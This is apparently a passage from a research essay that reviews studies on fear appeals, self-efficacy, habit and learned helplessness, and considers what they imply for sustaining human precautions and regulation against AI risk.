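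Self-efficacy may still matter, because telling people that an action is easy may be a poor way to convince them they can do it. One message in the sample tried to get people with an eating disorder, or their friends, to seek help by promising that it would be easy and that they only had to talk to someone. Bandura ranked this kind of persuasion well below a person's own successes as a source of self-efficacy. People can more readily accept on authority that a vaccine prevents tetanus, since few could find out for themselves.

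The experiments also can't separate the two beliefs well. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 comparisons that varied the efficacy information in frightening messages. Adding information about response efficacy alone produced an effect of 0.73, and adding both kinds produced 0.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only one paper varied self-efficacy separately.

For AI, response efficacy is probably the harder belief to establish. Campaigners can show people in a few minutes how to write to a legislator, but they can't cite a record of AI laws preventing catastrophes as a doctor can cite vaccine trials.

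### Controlling the fear instead of the danger

The worry that frightening people could backfire goes back to a 1953 experiment by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach. They gave American high-school students one of three illustrated lectures on dental hygiene, the most frightening of which dwelt on decayed teeth and diseased gums. A week later, students who had heard the mildest lecture had changed their habits most, with a net 36% moving towards the advice, compared with 8% after the most frightening lecture.

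Janis and Feshbach thought the students were defending themselves against anxiety. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the three reactions they described: people stop paying attention, turn on the speaker and reject the argument, or avoid the subject by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the danger.

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built these reactions into the extended parallel process model in 1992. According to the model, people who hear a warning first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. People who think they can deal with the threat try to control the danger by taking the precaution. Those who think they can't try to control their fear instead, and may deny the danger, refuse to think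 about it or decide that the speaker is manipulating them.

Li, Duong and colleagues (2023), in *When Cigarette Smoking Meets COVID-19*, name fatalism as a major form of fear control. Someone who accepts a danger as unchangeable no longer has to worry about what to do. On this account, fatalism can be a way of coping with fear as well as a conclusion from evidence. This also suggests that public warnings about AI risk failing if they tell people that AI may kill everyone without any hint of what they could do about it. Witte's model predicts that messages combining high threat with low efficacy will fail.

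The evidence for fear control is weaker than the model's popularity suggests. Li and colleagues cite Lucy Popova's review of 29 studies based on the model. Of the seven that tested whether fear leads to defensive reactions, two supported the idea, two contradicted it and three gave mixed results.

Some results of the survey by Li and colleagues also fit Witte's model badly. In August 2020 they showed 747 American smokers a news story about the dangers of smoking, COVID-19 or both. More frightened smokers had stronger intentions to quit. Under Witte's model, people who feel able to deal with a danger should be less afraid of it, but smokers with more faith in quitting were more afraid. But all the stories ended with advice on what to do, so we can learn little from the study about readers who get a warning without such advice.

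### Does a threat without a remedy backfire?

Health organisations disagree about whether to frighten people. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours doing so, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, thinks it doesn't work. Much of the scientific dispute is about people who doubt they can do anything about the threat.

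Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, distinguish a strong and a weak version of the claim that fear needs efficacy. In the strong version, a frightening message that offers no reassurance about efficacy leaves the audience less inclined to take the precaution than if it had heard nothing. In the weak version, the message only does less good, or none. They concluded that their data disprove the strong version and support the weak one. Peters, Ruiter and Kok, in *Threatening communication* (2013), had reached a more pessimistic view of fear from far fewer studies. The table compares their methods with those of Bigsby and Albarracín.

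| | Peters and colleagues | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 6 experiments | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people |
| Design | Each experiment varied both threat and efficacy | Each experiment compared a more frightening message with a milder one or none | The same as Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Outcome | Behaviour only | Average of attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Average of intentions and behaviour |
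| Measure of efficacy | High or low, as set by the experimenters | Whether the message contained a statement about efficacy | Whether the message raised, lowered or ignored each kind of efficacy |
| Result | Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high | *d* = 0.43 with a statement, 0.21 without | *d* = 0.35 with a statement that the action works, 0.18 with none |

The results conflict less than the conclusions. Peters and colleagues found that threat had no reliable effect on people with low efficacy, not that it did harm. With only six experiments, they could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

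The larger analysis has a different problem, which is that people may feel able to reduce a threat even when the message doesn't mention efficacy. People who see a film about tooth decay already know about toothbrushes, and most of them own one, so their intentions may well improve even if the film never mentions brushing. The effect of 0.21 therefore shows that a warning can work without a statement about efficacy, but not that it works on people who think nothing will help. This difference matters for AI, because most people have no well-known remedy in mind when they hear a warning about it.

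The two teams also measured different outcomes. What people say they intend is easier to change than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and reports that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw one without the frightening material. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* analysed 13 road safety experiments and found that threatening messages made drivers much more afraid but had no detectable effect on their driving.

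Finally, Tannenbaum and colleagues mostly compared different studies with each other. Studies that include efficacy statements may differ from the rest in many ways, and the team itself warns that such comparisons are correlational. Two of the experiments in its database show how much the results vary:

- Wong and Cappella (2009) warned smokers about smoking. The stronger threat had no effect when the message gave little reason to believe in quitting (*d* = −0.01) and a large one when it gave good reason (0.81).
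- Wurtele and Maddux (1987) urged women to exercise. The threat worked best with no efficacy message at all (1.42), slightly less well with both kinds (1.22), and not at all with a message about self-efficacy alone (−0.11). Each figure comes from only 40 women.

The closest thing to a direct test of the strong version uses messages designed to lower perceived efficacy, for instance by saying that breast self-examination is hard to do and misses many cancers. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on the recommended action, and the effect was still positive, at 0.23. In ten comparisons, the message described the action as difficult, and the effect was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. So even discouraging messages did not clearly backfire. But there were few of them, partly because researchers think it unethical to talk people out of protecting themselves,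 and a single message may not change a belief that someone has held for years.

The weak version is therefore well supported, at least for health. The strong version lacks good evidence, though nobody has properly tested it on people convinced that a danger is out of control. There is also little sign that very frightening messages generally do worse than moderately frightening ones, as they did in the dental lecture. Tannenbaum and colleagues could compare the two in 21 samples and found a difference close to zero.

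This research provides little evidence about precautions that have to last. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had about twice the effect when they recommended a single act (0.43) as when they recommended a repeated one (0.21), and about four in five samples measured the outcome on the same day. The effect also varied by subject. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for those about the environment or society, the subjects closest to AI. The 0.06 figure comes from 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues got a higher one, 0.24, from 13 samples. Still, a campaign about AI may not work as well as one about cancer.

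### When confidence replaces precaution

A belief in control can also make people careless. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer described experiments in which people treated chance events as if skill could affect them. In one, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket, and the seller picked for the rest. When later asked what they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen it wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others, although choosing didn't improve their odds.

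People seem to make a similar mistake about dangers. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average they thought themselves less likely than others to suffer misfortunes such as a drinking problem or an early heart attack, which can't be true of the whole group. This tendency, called optimistic bias, was stronger for misfortunes that the students thought people could control. Weinstein suggested that people think of what they do to stay safe and forget that others do it too.

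In *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (2002), Klein and Helweg-Larsen combined the existing research and confirmed that people who feel more in control of a danger tend to see themselves as safer than others. The strength of this link varied with nationality and between students and non-students.

Perceived control can make a person more or less likely to take precautions. Suppose a homeowner thinks that there is a 10% chance of a flood and that a pump would stop one flood in five. The pump then seems to reduce the risk by two percentage points. If a salesperson convinces the owner that it would stop half of all floods, the apparent benefit rises to five points. But if the sales talk also makes floods feel manageable, and the owner lowers the estimated chance of one to 3%, the apparent benefit is only 1.5 points. The owner then has less reason to buy the pump than before.

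Whether a sense of control leads people to take more precautions or fewer will depend on what they feel in control of. People have a reason to take a precaution if they believe it works, but lose that reason if they believe their skill or good sense already keeps them safe. Drivers will wear seat belts if they trust them, for example, but may not bother if they trust their own reflexes instead. Similarly, engineers who are sure they could switch off a misbehaving AI system might see little point in monitoring it closely.

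The evidence that confidence reduces precaution is mostly indirect. Langer studied bets, and Weinstein studied people's estimates of their own risk, not their precautions. Sheeran, Harris and Epton's finding that raising perceived risk slightly increases precautions offers some support, since lowering it presumably slightly reduces them. But the experiments collected by Sheeran and colleagues measured the overall effect of raising self-efficacy, including any complacency it caused, and behaviour still improved by 0.47. In health, at least, convincing people that they can take a precaution seems to do much more good than harm.

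### Dread and the demand for regulation

Research on how people see technological hazards appears to contradict all this. In studies summarised in *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new, how deadly and how controllable each one was. The hazards that people thought uncontrollable also tended to be ones that they dreaded, that could kill many people at once, and whose risks and benefits fell on different people. Slovic called this cluster of qualities "dread risk". Nuclear weapons and reactor accidents scored high on it, and bicycles and lawn mowers scored low.

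The more dread a hazard aroused, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the more they wanted strict regulation. Lack of control is one of the qualities in Slovic's dread cluster, so here feeling less control goes with more demand for precaution. Loss of control of AI has most of the qualities in that cluster, so people who take it seriously would probably want strict rules.

These studies can't show that uncontrollability by itself makes people want regulation, because reactor accidents differ from bicycle accidents in many other ways, including the number of people who could die at once. Slovic's studies also compared average ratings of different hazards, whereas the health research compares people who face the same hazard. The public could want tighter rules for nuclear power than for bicycles even if, among people who live near a reactor, those who feel most powerless do the least.

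The more important difference is in what people want done, and by whom. For example, someone who lives ten miles from a nuclear power station and cycles to work can't do anything about the reactor, so they might take no precautions against an accident but vote for a party that promises stricter inspections. They can do a good deal about their own safety on the road, so they might buy a helmet and bright lights and see no need for a law requiring either. This person would support regulation where they have little control and take precautions where they have a lot, which fits both Slovic's findings and protection motivation theory.

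The cyclist's vote still depends on a belief in control, because someone who thought inspectors couldn't make reactors safer would have no reason to vote for more of them, however much they dreaded an accident. Dread leads people to demand regulation when they feel unable to control a danger themselves but think a government could. A survey that asks only whether AI can be controlled can't reliably distinguish the people most eager for regulation from those who have given up entirely, because both may answer no.

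People can also want regulation without working for it. Slovic's participants only had to say how strictly the government should control each hazard. A citizen who works for an AI law has to spend an evening writing a letter or donate money to a campaign, so it matters again whether they think their effort will achieve anything.

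## Do control beliefs keep precautions going for months and years?

A campaign for an AI law can take years, and inspectors and monitoring teams must keep working long after the law passes. The experiments on frightening messages were mostly too short to show what keeps a precaution going. Research on health habits suggests that continuing is harder than starting. Kwasnicka, Dombrowski and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical explanations for maintenance of behaviour change*, note that relapse is common among people who join weight-loss programmes, quit smoking or cut down on alcohol, and that few studies follow people for long.

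### Expectations and satisfaction

In *Initiatives to Motivate Change*, Rothman sets out a theory from 2000 about why people who succeed in changing their behaviour so often return to their old behaviour. A smoker thinking of quitting has to compare life as a smoker with an imagined life without cigarettes. The decision depends on what they expect to gain and whether quitting seems possible. After three months without a cigarette, the same person can judge by experience. They may breathe more easily, or they may have gained weight and lost touch with friends who smoke. Rothman argues that people keep up a change only if they are satisfied with the results. On this view, response efficacy and self-efficacy matter most at the beginning.

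*Specifying the determinants of the initiation and maintenance of behavior change* (2006) tested the theory on 591 smokers who had enrolled in an eight-week programme. The researchers measured self-efficacy and satisfaction at the end of the programme, two months later and nine months later, and used each measurement to predict who would be off cigarettes at the next check, the last of which was at 15 months. Each time, they used people's record so far to class them as either still quitting or maintaining an earlier success. Self-efficacy predicted later success among people who were still quitting, while satisfaction generally predicted it among those maintaining. These are correlations, and people who find it easy to stay off cigarettes are probably more satisfied for that reason.

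In other studies, smokers who are confident at the outset are more likely to be abstinent 18 months later, which appears to contradict Rothman. Rothman replies that this result cannot show that confidence helps people stay abstinent after quitting. For example, if 40 of 100 confident smokers and 20 of 100 doubtful ones quit, and half of the quitters in each group relapse, then 20 confident smokers and 10 doubtful ones are still abstinent after 18 months. Confidence at the outset predicts abstinence at 18 months in this example, even though it has no effect on whether quitters relapse.

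If Rothman is right, a campaign that recruits people with large promises can later lose them because of those promises. Volunteers who expected their letters to produce an AI law within a year will probably be less satisfied with a parliamentary inquiry than those who expected no results so soon.

### Confidence in starting, continuing and recovering

The German psychologist Ralf Schwarzer gives confidence a role throughout, but divides it into several beliefs. Schwarzer's health action process approach has two phases. In the first, people form an intention, which depends on how large the risk seems, what they expect from acting and whether they think they could do it. In the second, they plan when and how to act, prepare for obstacles, and then try to act and keep going. Three kinds of self-efficacy matter along the way:

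- Task self-efficacy is confidence that one can start.
- Maintenance self-efficacy is confidence that one can continue when the action turns out to be harder or duller than expected.
- Recovery self-efficacy is confidence that one can resume after a lapse.

An engineer who agrees to read an AI system's activity logs every Friday may be sure of reading the first batch but doubt they will keep it up through a product launch. After missing three Fridays, the engineer may decide that the attempt has failed and stop altogether, which better training in how to read logs would not prevent.

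Researchers measure task self-efficacy and maintenance self-efficacy with separate questions. *Maintenance of Physical Activity and Exercise Capacity After Rehabilitation*, a trial with heart patients, measured task self-efficacy by asking whether patients were confident that they could adjust to an active life. It measured maintenance self-efficacy partly by asking whether they could exercise regularly "even if I do not see any positive effects". Anyone who takes precautions against AI catastrophe for years will need that sort of confidence. But Rothman's theory implies that it may not be enough, because people who see no good results will tend to give up, however able they feel.

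When Kwasnicka and colleagues asked experts which theories explain lasting change, ten of the 25 who replied suggested Schwarzer's approach. The team reviewed 100 theories and sorted their explanations into five groups. According to these theories, people keep going because they find the behaviour satisfying or in keeping with who they are, because they monitor themselves and deal with obstacles, because they have energy and money to spare, because the behaviour has become a habit, or because the people and places around them support it. Control beliefs fit mainly into the group about self-monitoring and obstacles. The review collected hypotheses, not test results, so it cannot show which of the five matters most.

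### When a precaution works and nothing happens

Neil Weinstein's precaution adoption process model, one of the theories in the review, proposes that people need some positive reason, as well as a wish to avoid harm, to keep up a precaution that takes continuing effort. A dieter can get that reason every week by seeing progress on the scales. A household that pays to have its cellar pump serviced each year may wait much longer, because if floods come once a century on average, it has a 74% chance of going 30 years without a flood.

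Years without a disaster also don't give people much evidence that a precaution works. For example, suppose an observer thinks a precaution is equally likely to halve a 2% annual risk of disaster or to do nothing. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% if the precaution works and 82% if it doesn't. After ten such years, the observer should be only 52.5% confident that it works.

An observer might also consider a third possibility, that the annual risk was only 0.1% all along, and start by giving each of the three a one-in-three chance. After ten quiet years, the observer still gives a 33% probability that the precaution works, but the probability that there was never much danger has risen to 37%. People who reason correctly can therefore lose interest in a precaution that has been protecting them.

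Disease screening raises a similar problem. Rothman and colleagues suggest that after several clear mammograms, some women may expect the next to be clear too, and so see less risk in going, while others may feel that a bad result is due. They expect the first group to respond better to messages about the benefits of screening and the second to messages about the dangers of skipping it. A message that persuaded a woman to attend her first screening may therefore not persuade her to attend later ones.

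Habit is one way to keep up a precaution that has no visible results. Drivers fasten their seat belts without looking for evidence that the belt helped on their last journey. Rothman defines a habit as behaviour whose value people no longer feel any need to question. In an organisation, a fixed procedure or a legal duty can have the same effect. If a law requires a company to test its AI models every six months, the tests do not depend on whether managers found the last round satisfying. Some AI precautions also produce visible results. Testers who find a dangerous fault before release know that they have achieved something, but a team that guards a model against theft may see nothing happen for months.

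### Masks, distance and clean hands

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study precautions that millions of people had to repeat every day. For *Personal protective behaviors in response to COVID-19*, Hinssen and Dohle (2023) surveyed 328 German adults, matched to the population in age and gender, in mid-November 2020. They asked about the beliefs described by protection motivation theory and about people's intentions for the next four weeks. A month later, 278 of the participants completed a second survey about what they had done.

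The table gives the main results, with standardised coefficients in the middle three columns. A coefficient of 0.50 means that people one standard deviation higher on the belief scored half a standard deviation higher on the outcome, when the other beliefs in the model were equal.

| Precaution | Self-efficacy → intention | Response efficacy → intention | Perceived costs → later behaviour | Variation in behaviour explained by intention |
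|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a distance | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.16 | 30% |
| Washing hands | 0.88 | No clear link | −0.17 | 52% |
| Wearing a mask | 0.80 | 0.14 | No clear link | 28% |

Self-efficacy was the best predictor of all three intentions, and people with stronger intentions took more precautions. Self-efficacy was linked to keeping a distance both through intention and directly (0.29). This fits Schwarzer's view that confidence still matters after people have decided to act.

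The very high coefficients for hand-washing and masks should be read with some caution. People answered one question about whether they were confident that they could always wash their hands thoroughly after coming home, and another about whether they intended to. In two of the three models, the correlation between self-efficacy and intention was between 0.86 and 0.90, so the survey may partly have measured one attitude twice. The first survey also did not record what people were already doing. Someone who had washed their hands carefully since March would probably feel confident in November, intend to continue and still be doing it in December, even if confidence had no effect.

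The results on inconvenience may be more useful. People who found distancing or hand-washing a nuisance intended to do it as much as anyone else, but a month later they had done less of it. Hinssen and Dohle suggest that people who are comfortable when they fill in a questionnaire underestimate how much discomfort will affect them later. A company could make the same mistake if it promised to delay any unsafe AI model when no rival was about to launch a competing model.

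Some of the burdens were also real obstacles. Many participants wrote that they could not keep their distance in crowded places. Hinssen and Dohle cite a British survey in which people with low incomes and savings were as willing as others to isolate themselves but less likely to do it, often because they could not work from home. A low self-efficacy score may accurately reflect someone's circumstances, in which case encouragement will not change much. Hospitals have had more success putting alcohol rub within reach of busy staff, so they don't have to walk to the sink.

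Rui, Yang and Chen (2021) found a very different result for self-efficacy in China, reported in *Information Sources, Risk Perception, and Efficacy Appraisal’s Prediction of Engagement*. They ran six surveys in six large cities between 7 February and 23 April 2020, with 1,942 participants in total. Self-efficacy did not predict in any of the six surveys whether people stayed at home, wore masks or washed their hands.

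Response efficacy, as Rui and colleagues called it, predicted staying at home more in only the first two of six surveys. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with 1.35 times the odds of staying at home more in the first survey and 1.36 times the odds in the second. In the other four, the odds ratio was between 0.91 and 1.19, where 1 means no link, and was never statistically significant. Over the same period, people began to go out more but kept washing their hands and wearing masks about as often.

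The study gives only weak support for reading this decline as a control belief wearing off. Each survey sampled different people, so the data cannot show whether any individual's belief or behaviour changed. The decline is probably more than chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the second survey (1.11 to 1.66) and the fourth (0.77 to 1.09) do not overlap. But businesses were reopening by then, and many people may have gone out because they had to go to work.

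The questions on response efficacy were also unusual. They were about whether modern medical knowledge can control COVID-19 and whether patients who follow their doctors' advice can be cured, not whether staying at home prevents infection. So in February, greater faith in medicine was linked to staying at home more, although one might have expected such faith to make people careless. This faith is closer to believing that experts can control a risk than to response efficacy as most researchers use the term.

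There are also ordinary explanations for the lack of a link with self-efficacy. The questions were about protective measures in general, not masks or hand-washing in particular. The government had ordered people to wear masks and, in Wuhan, to stay at home, so people had to comply whether or not they felt confident. Nearly everyone reported wearing a mask almost all the time, which left little variation for any belief to predict. Such rules can keep people taking a precaution they have no particular confidence in, at least while someone enforces them.

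### Flood precautions over eighteen months

People get constant reminders of the danger during a pandemic, but a household may have to stay prepared for a flood for years without seeing one. Most studies of flood precautions rely on a single survey, as Hudson, Thieken and Bubeck point out in *The challenges of longitudinal surveys in the flood risk domain*, and researchers cannot assume that people's views stay the same afterwards.

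Seebauer and Babcicky (2020), in *(Almost) all Quiet Over One and a Half Years*, surveyed 554 Austrian households in flood-prone areas twice, a year and a half apart. They used cross-lagged models to test whether beliefs come before precautions or the other way round. For fatalism, such a model estimates whether households that were more fatalistic in the first survey had taken fewer precautions by the second than less fatalistic households that had started out equally well prepared. It also estimates whether better-prepared households later became less fatalistic. The models covered seven precautions, from coordinating with neighbours to structural changes to the building. They included fatalism, risk perception, fear, denial, wishful thinking, and reliance on other people or on public flood defences, but not self-efficacy or response efficacy.

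Seebauer and Babcicky found hardly any effects in either direction. The clearest exceptions were denial and reliance on public protection, which held precautions back. They conclude that the causal claims in earlier one-off surveys are questionable.

They also give a less damaging explanation, which is that very little changed. There was no flood or new policy between the two surveys, and people's views were about as stable as personality traits. A cross-lagged model relates earlier differences to later changes, so it can detect little when hardly anyone changes. The study therefore does not show what would happen if a household suddenly lost faith in its flood barrier. It does suggest that ordinary differences in these attitudes will not, on their own, lead to many new precautions over 18 months.

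*Explaining Changes in Threat Appraisal, Coping Appraisal and Flood Risk-Reducing Behavior* (Bubeck, Osberghaus and Thieken, 2023) found more change in a larger German panel, a nationwide survey with a sample of 2,680. It compared people with themselves at different times, which removes the influence of anything about a person that stays fixed. People's coping appraisals, which cover self-efficacy, response efficacy and costs, shifted over time in the direction that goes with taking fewer precautions. Flood campaigns may therefore have to keep renewing people's sense of control to stop it from declining.

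### Can confidence make people try less hard?

Some psychologists think that self-efficacy can reduce later effort. In papers from 2001 and 2002, Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues had students play repeated rounds of Mastermind, a game in which players deduce a hidden code from feedback on their guesses. When they compared each student's rounds, they found that students tended to do worse after feeling more confident, even though surveys that compare different people usually find that the confident ones perform better. In one experiment they raised some students' confidence, and those students did worse in the next round.

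In Vancouver's explanation, people compare where they are with where they want to be and put in enough effort to close the gap. A player who feels sure they have nearly cracked the code sees a small gap and checks the clues less carefully. By the same reasoning, a company that feels sure its AI model is safe might cut its testing short.

Bandura and Edwin Locke, a psychologist known for work on goals, replied in 2003. They cited nine meta-analyses in which people with higher self-efficacy performed better. They also argued that the thermostat comparison is incomplete, because people who reach a goal often set themselves a harder one, and confident people are more likely to do so. The company that feels sure of its testing might then look for subtler faults.

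The nine meta-analyses don't settle the matter, because people who have done well in the past have good reason to be confident and will probably do well again. To separate the effect of confidence from that of past success, researchers have to follow the same person over time. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006) did this with students' exam results and with a computer-based learning task. In both studies, good performance raised later self-efficacy, but self-efficacy did not raise later performance. *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance* (2006) used a simulated air traffic control task and found, in line with Vancouver, that people did worse on the trials for which they felt more able.

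Sitzmann and Yeo (2013) combined studies of this kind in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*. Within the same person, self-efficacy correlated with later performance at 0.23, and past performance correlated with later self-efficacy at about 0.4. When they adjusted for the steady trend in each person's results over time, the correlation between self-efficacy and later performance fell to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

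Learning the piano illustrates why the trend matters. Over a year of lessons, a student's skill and confidence both rise. They correlate even if confidence has no effect, because practice improves both. Removing the trend narrows the comparison to whether people play unusually well after feeling unusually confident, and on average they do not.

Bandura's side can still reasonably reply that the pianist may have practised all year because of a belief that the pieces were within reach. If so, confidence helped to cause the trend, and removing the trend also removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. The estimate of 0.06 would then be too low, while 0.23 is probably too high because it includes all the effects of practice as effects of confidence.

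The average is close to zero, not negative, so it also gives little support to the idea that confidence generally makes people complacent. Complacency seems more likely when people can't tell how well they are doing, as in Mastermind, where a player can feel close to the answer and be wrong. It is also hard to tell how well precautions against rare disasters are working. Bandura accepted a version of this point. He held that some self-doubt helps people while they prepare for a challenge, because it gives them a reason to learn, but harms them once they have to perform. Most precaution against AI catastrophe is preparation, so an engineer who is confident they can inspect a system, but worried about what the inspection may have missed, will probably inspect it better than one who has no doubts.

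### How much of the link is causal?

Sheeran, Maki and colleagues pooled randomised experiments whose results suggest that raising self-efficacy leads people to take more health precautions, but the pooled result does not separate people who started a precaution from people who continued one. In surveys, people who keep up a precaution may simply have the money and time that make it easier both to feel confident and to persist.

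A reasonable guess is that less than half of the link between self-efficacy and persistence is causal. About three-quarters of the correlation in Sitzmann and Yeo's analysis disappeared after controlling for the trend. Some of what disappeared was probably a real effect, but most surveys of precautions do even less to account for what people were doing before. The guess is rough because performance in a game or an exam is not the same as persistence; someone can keep up a weekly check for ten years and do it badly.

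There is too little evidence even to guess whether response efficacy keeps precautions going for months or years. The German COVID-19 survey lasted only a month, the Chinese surveys measured a different belief, and the Austrian models did not include response efficacy.

A belief could also be essential to a precaution and still predict it poorly. The £150 pump was worth buying if its chance of working was above 7.5%. Owners who put that chance at 30% and at 80% should both buy one, so a survey of such people would find no link between their confidence and their decision. An owner should change their mind only if their estimate falls below 7.5%.

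Research on health precautions has mostly involved people whose confidence is well above any threshold at which a precaution stops seeming worthwhile. In the Chinese surveys, average self-efficacy never fell below 5.8 out of 7. Making such people a little more confident probably won't keep them taking precautions much longer. With AI, far more people may be close to the threshold, and a small loss of confidence could be enough to make them stop.

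## Where does fatalism come from, and does it stop people preparing?

Fatalists are well below that threshold. A few people may come to fatalism through something like the Idle Argument, but psychologists have mostly looked for its origins in experience, and their best-known research on this began with experiments on dogs.

### Learning that nothing works

In the 1960s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania noticed by accident that dogs failed to escape electric shocks if they had earlier received shocks they could not control. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether the earlier shocks themselves or the lack of control caused this failure. They strapped dogs into a harness and gave them 64 shocks. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Eight "yoked" dogs received shocks of the same length, but pressing the panel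 had no effect. Eight more received no shocks at this stage.

A day later, each dog went into a box with a barrier across the middle. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping over the barrier.

| Experience in the harness | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
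| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| The same shocks, with no control | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

Dogs that had been able to end the shocks did about as well as dogs that had never been shocked, so the shocks alone did not cause the passivity. Seligman and Maier proposed that a dog compares the chance that a shock ends when the dog acts with the chance that it ends when the dog does nothing. The difference is the dog's marginal influence. A yoked dog learns that its influence is zero, expects the same in the box and stops trying. To learn this, it has to notice what happens both when it acts and when it does nothing.

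In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to jump the barrier before they received uncontrollable shocks in the harness, and they still jumped normally afterwards. Another nine first received shocks in the box that they could not end by jumping. They later became as passive as dogs that had never been in the box, so the early experience of control protected the first nine.

*Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) describes an attempt to cure four dogs that had stopped escaping electric shocks. The researchers removed the barrier to the safe side, opened a window there and called "Here, boy". One dog began to cross. The researchers had to drag the other three across on leashes many times before they crossed on their own. After that, all four dogs escaped or avoided the shock on every trial.

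Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, adapted the yoked design for 96 students. Some students could stop a loud tone by pressing a button, and for others the button did nothing. Further groups got either solvable or impossible puzzles. Everyone then got a task they could do, either stopping a tone by sliding a knob or solving anagrams. In three of the four experiments, students who had lacked control did worse, even when the two tasks had little in common. In the fourth, where impossible puzzles came before anagrams, a clear effect appeared only when the researchers repeated the experiment with four impossible puzzles instead of three.

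Each group had only eight students, who knew both tasks belonged to the same experiment. Hiroto and Seligman said they did not know whether any helplessness persisted outside the laboratory. The helpless students also reported trying as hard as everyone else, which fits poorly with the theory that people fail because they stop trying.

People can become passive without a run of failures. Hiroto (1974) found that people were worse at escaping a loud noise if the instructions described the task as a matter of chance, or if they had an external locus of control.

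In the experiment described in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), depressed students did much better on anagrams when they blamed an earlier failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than on their own incompetence. So the helplessness in these experiments may be closer to low self-efficacy than to fatalism.

### Learning that something works

In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that their theory of learned helplessness was the wrong way round. Passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity, and animals learn that they have control. This helps explain why passivity in dogs usually wore off within two or three days, which would be odd if they had learned that their actions made no difference.

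*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence, most of which comes from male rats. Some rats could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel, while others received the same shocks but could not end them. Both escapable and inescapable shocks excite serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, and strong activity there makes a rat fearful and passive. If the rat can end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces the brainstem cells' activity.

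Two experiments support this account. When researchers silenced that part of the cortex, rats with a working wheel still turned it as well as ever but later became as passive as yoked rats. When researchers activated that part in rats whose wheels did nothing, the rats later escaped normally. Protection therefore depended on the cortex's response rather than on whether the rat actually had control.

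The revision changes what a remedy should do. Under the original theory, a helpless person needs to unlearn the false belief that their actions make no difference. Under the revised one, ending the bad experience or arguing against its lesson may not be enough, because the person also needs experience of being in control. Baratta and colleagues add that, in rats, this control has to come during something unpleasant, since activating the cortex without shocks gave no later protection. The animal also has to learn that its action produces the result, rather than just acting out of habit. Female rats tended to learn to turn the wheel by habit, and control did not protect them unless researchers blocked the habit circuits.

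If the same is true of people, campaigners who win a small but hard-fought change to a company's safety policy should cope better with later defeats than campaigners who have only heard encouraging talks. A fixed testing schedule may keep an AI company's engineers testing, as habits do for other precautions, but it would do little for their morale unless they saw their tests lead to fixes. Baratta and colleagues say that applying their findings to human therapy is speculative. Applying them to AI risk is more speculative still, because the rats became passive in reaction to pain minutes or days earlier, whereas fatalism about AI is an opinion about the coming decades.

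Fatalism about AI must come mostly from what people hear or from their experience of other problems. *A wise person plants a tree*, an interview study in Poland, found something similar with climate change. Participants became more hopeless as they learned about failed efforts to stop it, although they also kept looking for reasons to hope.

### One collapsed building or a whole street

The psychologist John McClure, of Victoria University of Wellington, has studied how descriptions of a disaster can make people more or less fatalistic. He thought that people often overlook the difference between an earthquake, which nobody can stop, and the collapse of buildings, which engineers can do a great deal to prevent.

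The experiments rest on the idea that when one building collapses and its neighbours stand, people look for something unusual about that building, such as a poor design. When the whole street collapses, they blame the strength of the earthquake. NZSM Online's *Earthquake Perceptions* describes a study in which McClure's team gave people written scenarios that varied in this way. People thought the damage was more preventable when it was confined to particular buildings, and also when other earthquakes had damaged buildings of the same type.

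*When earthquake damage is seen as preventable* (McClure et al., 1999) found the same effect of selective damage in two further studies, one with students and one with the public. *The effects of media descriptions on judgements about earthquakes* tested different kinds of news report on 160 students. Reports of damage to specific buildings led students to blame controllable causes such as design. Reports of general destruction, or of the earthquake's force, led them to expect more damage and to see less of it as preventable.

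All these experiments changed people's judgements, but none showed that anyone then took a precaution, such as securing a bookcase to the wall. In the 1999 studies, people who disliked taking risks had prepared more.

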